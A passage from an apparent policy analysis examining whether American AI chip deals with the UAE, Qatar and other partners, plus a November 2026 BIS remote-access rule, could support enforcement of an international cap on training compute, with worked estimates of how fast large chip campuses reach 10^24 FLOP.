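The agreement between Microsoft and G42 has more detailed safeguards than any of these, although its text is not public either. A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review compliance, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. But the agreement appears to cover only the computing that Microsoft operates in G42's buildings. Stargate UAE, a much larger project with OpenAI and other American companies, had no equivalent agreement in October 2025.

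None of the deals has a published clause about a later international limit, but the United States may not need one to change the supply of chips. The July rule is an American regulation that BIS issued without the usual notice and public comment. BIS could presumably amend it just as quickly to restrict supply to countries that had joined a compute limit. This ability to change the rules quickly also makes American promises less reassuring to partners. In November 2026, Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026).

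American companies would also hold four-fifths of the chips under the reported Emirati plan and two-thirds in Qatar. If the United States joined a limit, it could probably bind those companies by domestic law wherever they operated. It would need the host governments' cooperation mainly for the remaining chips, although Qatar would have 100,000 of these, far more than most countries have.

### Pax Silica and AUKUS

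Pax Silica is nonbinding and commits its members to much less. In March the Carnegie Endowment noted that the group had no licensing requirements. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the group is unfocused but still considers it the best placed of its kind.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members, including the Emirates and Qatar, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints much of the text, which calls for cooperation in protecting sensitive technology and proposes five working groups, including one on the security of AI systems and one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The signatories also agreed to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

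These declarations state a common purpose and are not supply contracts, so most rows of the table do not apply to them. The working groups could later agree on a common way to record chips, which would help a treaty. But the statement from June's Pax Silica summit points away from limits, because its signatories put growth ahead of strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

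Membership does not guarantee easy access to chips either. Singapore was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration. One day later, BIS released a rule extending the licence requirement for advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries.

The AUKUS defence pact includes joint work on military AI. In April 2023 its three members tested drones together in Britain and exchanged AI models during the trial. That December, their defence ministers announced plans to use common algorithms on patrol aircraft to process sonar buoy data. The partners share software and data, and their public statements about this work contain no chip quotas, inspection rights or provision for a compute limit.

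A limit on training compute would probably have little effect on these projects, since a model that recognises submarines from sonar should need far less than 10^24 FLOP. Inspection would be a bigger problem, because the three governments would be very reluctant to show foreign inspectors the computers that process their military data, even if those computers were well within the limit.

### The November 2026 rule

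The rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 is the first American chip control aimed mainly at how companies use chips after export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in export controls. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100 chips. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid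 it by spreading a customer's work over several sites. MIRI's draft treaty tries to prevent similar evasion.

The rule also covers chips already installed. If a foreign data centre later starts giving a restricted company this much computing power, its operator must get permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that operators who already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also applies if someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company.

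Suppliers have to ask who a data centre's customers are and keep records of the answers. If the operator will not tell them, they should presume it has a prohibited customer, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require licences. American companies can still ship chips to their own operations there without one, but must report to BIS every month.

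BIS used the same rule to formally rescind the diffusion rule, so American policy now has no common cap for middle powers. It combines special terms for favoured partners with a worldwide check on whether customers are Chinese. An Emirati or American company that wants to train a very large model in Abu Dhabi can easily pass that check.

### What a campus could train in seven hours

A compute limit would ask how much training a data centre does, whoever the customer is. The calculation for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is simple. With the chip speed and 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, N H100 chips reach it in

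10^24 / (N × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^9 / N seconds.

| Number of H100 chips | Where the number comes from | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips | About 5 years |
| 750 | BIS's threshold for remote access | 39 days |
| 35,000 | Saudi and Emirati approvals in 2025 | 20 hours |
| 50,000 | The diffusion rule's basic cap for a middle country | 14 hours |
| 100,000 | QAI's allowance in Qatar | 7 hours |
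| 300,000 | Qatar's total allowance | 2.3 hours |

The Gulf states will mostly receive chips newer and faster than H100s, which would shorten these times. Qatar's chips will be divided among several operators, so a single run is unlikely to use all 300,000. But these details matter little when the ceiling is so low. The diffusion rule's cap would have been far too high to enforce that ceiling, and even a Chinese company that stayed under BIS's new threshold could finish a banned run in less than six weeks.

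A campus with 100,000 chips could break the ban with a seven-hour training run, less than a thousandth of a year, and spend the rest of the year serving users. Or the operator could set aside 1,000 of the chips and finish the run in 29 days. Inspectors who knew only how many chips the campus had and how much electricity it used would probably notice nothing unusual, so they would also need to know what the chips were running.

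Restricting data flows between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart describe, would help. But a single group of 128 H100s could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. Inspectors could require groups of 16, which would each take about five years, though such small groups might struggle to run the largest models efficiently. If inspectors allowed larger groups, they would need some way to check that none spent months on training.

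A higher ceiling would be much easier to enforce. At 10^27 FLOP, all 100,000 chips would have to train for about nine and a half months to reach the limit, and 1,000 hidden chips would need 79 years. Fairly rough checks on how the campus used its chips could catch a violation of that size. Today's partnerships could fit under a high ceiling on training with modest changes to their terms, but fitting under MIRI's ceiling would take much closer inspection than any published term requires.

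Gan's model supports limiting the number of chips during a pause. But a freeze on new chips would conflict with the United States' promise to approve exports to Qatar through 2028, even if Qatar never trained a large model.

### Records that a treaty could reuse

On a more hopeful reading, the partnerships are already building some of what a treaty would need. Exporters have to keep records, suppliers have to ask about customers, and an American export control officer in the Emirates works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. Some host governments are adding requirements. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An international register like the one Belfield proposes could start from this information.

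The November rule also offers a legal model for a compute limit. BIS now requires operators to get permission before using installed chips for a certain purpose, and it could in principle require the same for any training run above an agreed size, whoever the customer was. But WilmerHale questions whether the law gives BIS this much authority, and notes that BIS earlier urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. If a court struck the rule down, Congress would have to act before the United States could use this approach to carry out a treaty.

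Chavez's study gives several reasons to doubt that current oversight would reveal a banned training run. Export licences give officials little continuing information about how an operator runs a data centre. Even the stricter American programme for approving trusted data centres, which the November rule abolished, did not necessarily show them how operators allocated their compute or trained their models. In October 2025 no American agency was responsible for monitoring the use of exported AI technology across all these sites.

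Chavez also describes a problem called drift. An operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, a new building and extra cooling. Each step seems minor and complies with the rules, but the site eventually becomes far more powerful than the one that officials reviewed. A treaty could deal with this by counting all the chips on a campus at regular intervals. Under the July rule for the Emirates, by contrast, approved users no longer need to apply for each purchase, and BIS expects to receive about 50 fewer licence applications a year as a result.

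War makes chips even harder to count. In March 2026, attacks hit two Amazon data centre facilities in the Emirates, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore some of the data held there, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Inspectors would need a way to confirm chip losses, since an operator could move chips elsewhere and report them destroyed.

The largest obstacle to reusing these arrangements may be who does the inspecting. The United States designed them to keep China out, and the terms that Chavez expected include a ban on Chinese personnel. China would be unlikely to accept a limit that only American officials checked. The United States and the host would have to make an exception to one of the main conditions on which the host got its chips before Chinese or international inspectors could enter a Gulf campus. Remote measurements or inspectors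 from a neutral country might avoid the problem, but they would make the host's experience with American inspectors less useful.

### Investors who would lose from a limit

The partnerships may be creating opponents of a limit. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi should cost more than $30 billion, according to The National, and Humain is aiming for more than six gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2034. Emirati investors also own shares in the companies that would use the chips. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM.

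How much a host would lose under a ban on training new models depends on how much of its income comes from training, and those shares are not public. In a hypothetical case, a $30 billion campus expects to earn $6 billion a year. If a fifth of that came from training, a ban would cost it up to $1.2 billion a year, and the treaty's sponsors might be able to compensate the owners. If four-fifths did, the loss could reach $4.8 billion a year, and compensation would be much harder to agree on.

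Promises to supply chips strengthen the host country's case for compensation. Qatar could reasonably say that it had accepted security conditions in return for 300,000 chips and should not lose the chips because of a treaty it did not negotiate. Saudi Arabia could point out that the United States had let its neighbours build first. A freeze would preserve whatever differences existed between these countries when it took effect.

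But Gulf governments may have little power to block a limit that the United States wants. Their chips, and much of the software that runs on them, come from American companies. G42 has to worry about its supply whenever its approval is about to expire. If Washington made future deliveries depend on joining a limit, a host government might sign even if it objected.

Chavez warns that partners could also use their capital to steer American policy, and that American AI companies could come to depend on Gulf money. American companies would also be the main users of the Gulf campuses. They would have reason to oppose a strict limit even without the partnerships, but the partnerships give them more to lose and bring them foreign allies.

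Present evidence somewhat favors the less hopeful reading, that today's partnerships would not fit, if the limit is a freeze on chips or a very low training ceiling. The money and promised deliveries are real, but no published term requires anyone to record the size of a training run. The evidence is more evenly balanced for a ceiling above the largest existing runs, because hosts would lose little at first and better records would be enough to enforce it.

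### What would separate the two readings

Several events in 2027 should provide better evidence, including companies' comments on the November rule, which are due by 19 January. If data centre operators accept detailed records and object mainly to the paperwork, a treaty that needed similar records would probably meet limited resistance. If they argue that no government should know what their customers run, even a high limit would be hard to check.

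BIS has to decide by 6 April what to do about G42 and Core42. It could renew their access on the condition that they log large training runs and let inspectors see the logs. That would show that a partnership can lead to the kind of inspection a limit needs. If BIS asks only for American ownership or more investment in the United States, the renewal would tie the Emirates more closely to American companies without making a limit easier to enforce.

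The UN dialogue on AI in New York in May will give governments a chance to say whether they would support limits on compute. Comparing countries with and without chip deals would be misleading, because governments with large AI ambitions are more likely both to seek chips and to oppose limits. Researchers studying nuclear guarantees face the same problem. It would be more informative to follow one government's position before and after its chips arrived, or to compare it with a government that wanted a similar deal and had to wait.

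A small technical trial could test the inspection question. Qatar or the Emirates could let engineers from a country outside the partnership try to confirm that one part of a campus was only serving users, without seeing the users' data. If the host and the American operators agreed and the method worked, negotiators could use a method developed within existing partnerships in a treaty. If they refused, their reasons would show whether they were protecting security secrets or commercial ones.

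The unpublished contracts would also help answer this question. If they entitle the host to compensation when a new law or treaty interrupts deliveries, someone will have to pay for a limit, and its sponsors should find out how much before they negotiate it. If the contracts allow either side to suspend deliveries under an international agreement, the promised chips would be much less of an obstacle. Governments could add a suspension clause to new deals now, before the buyer has built anything that depends on the chips.
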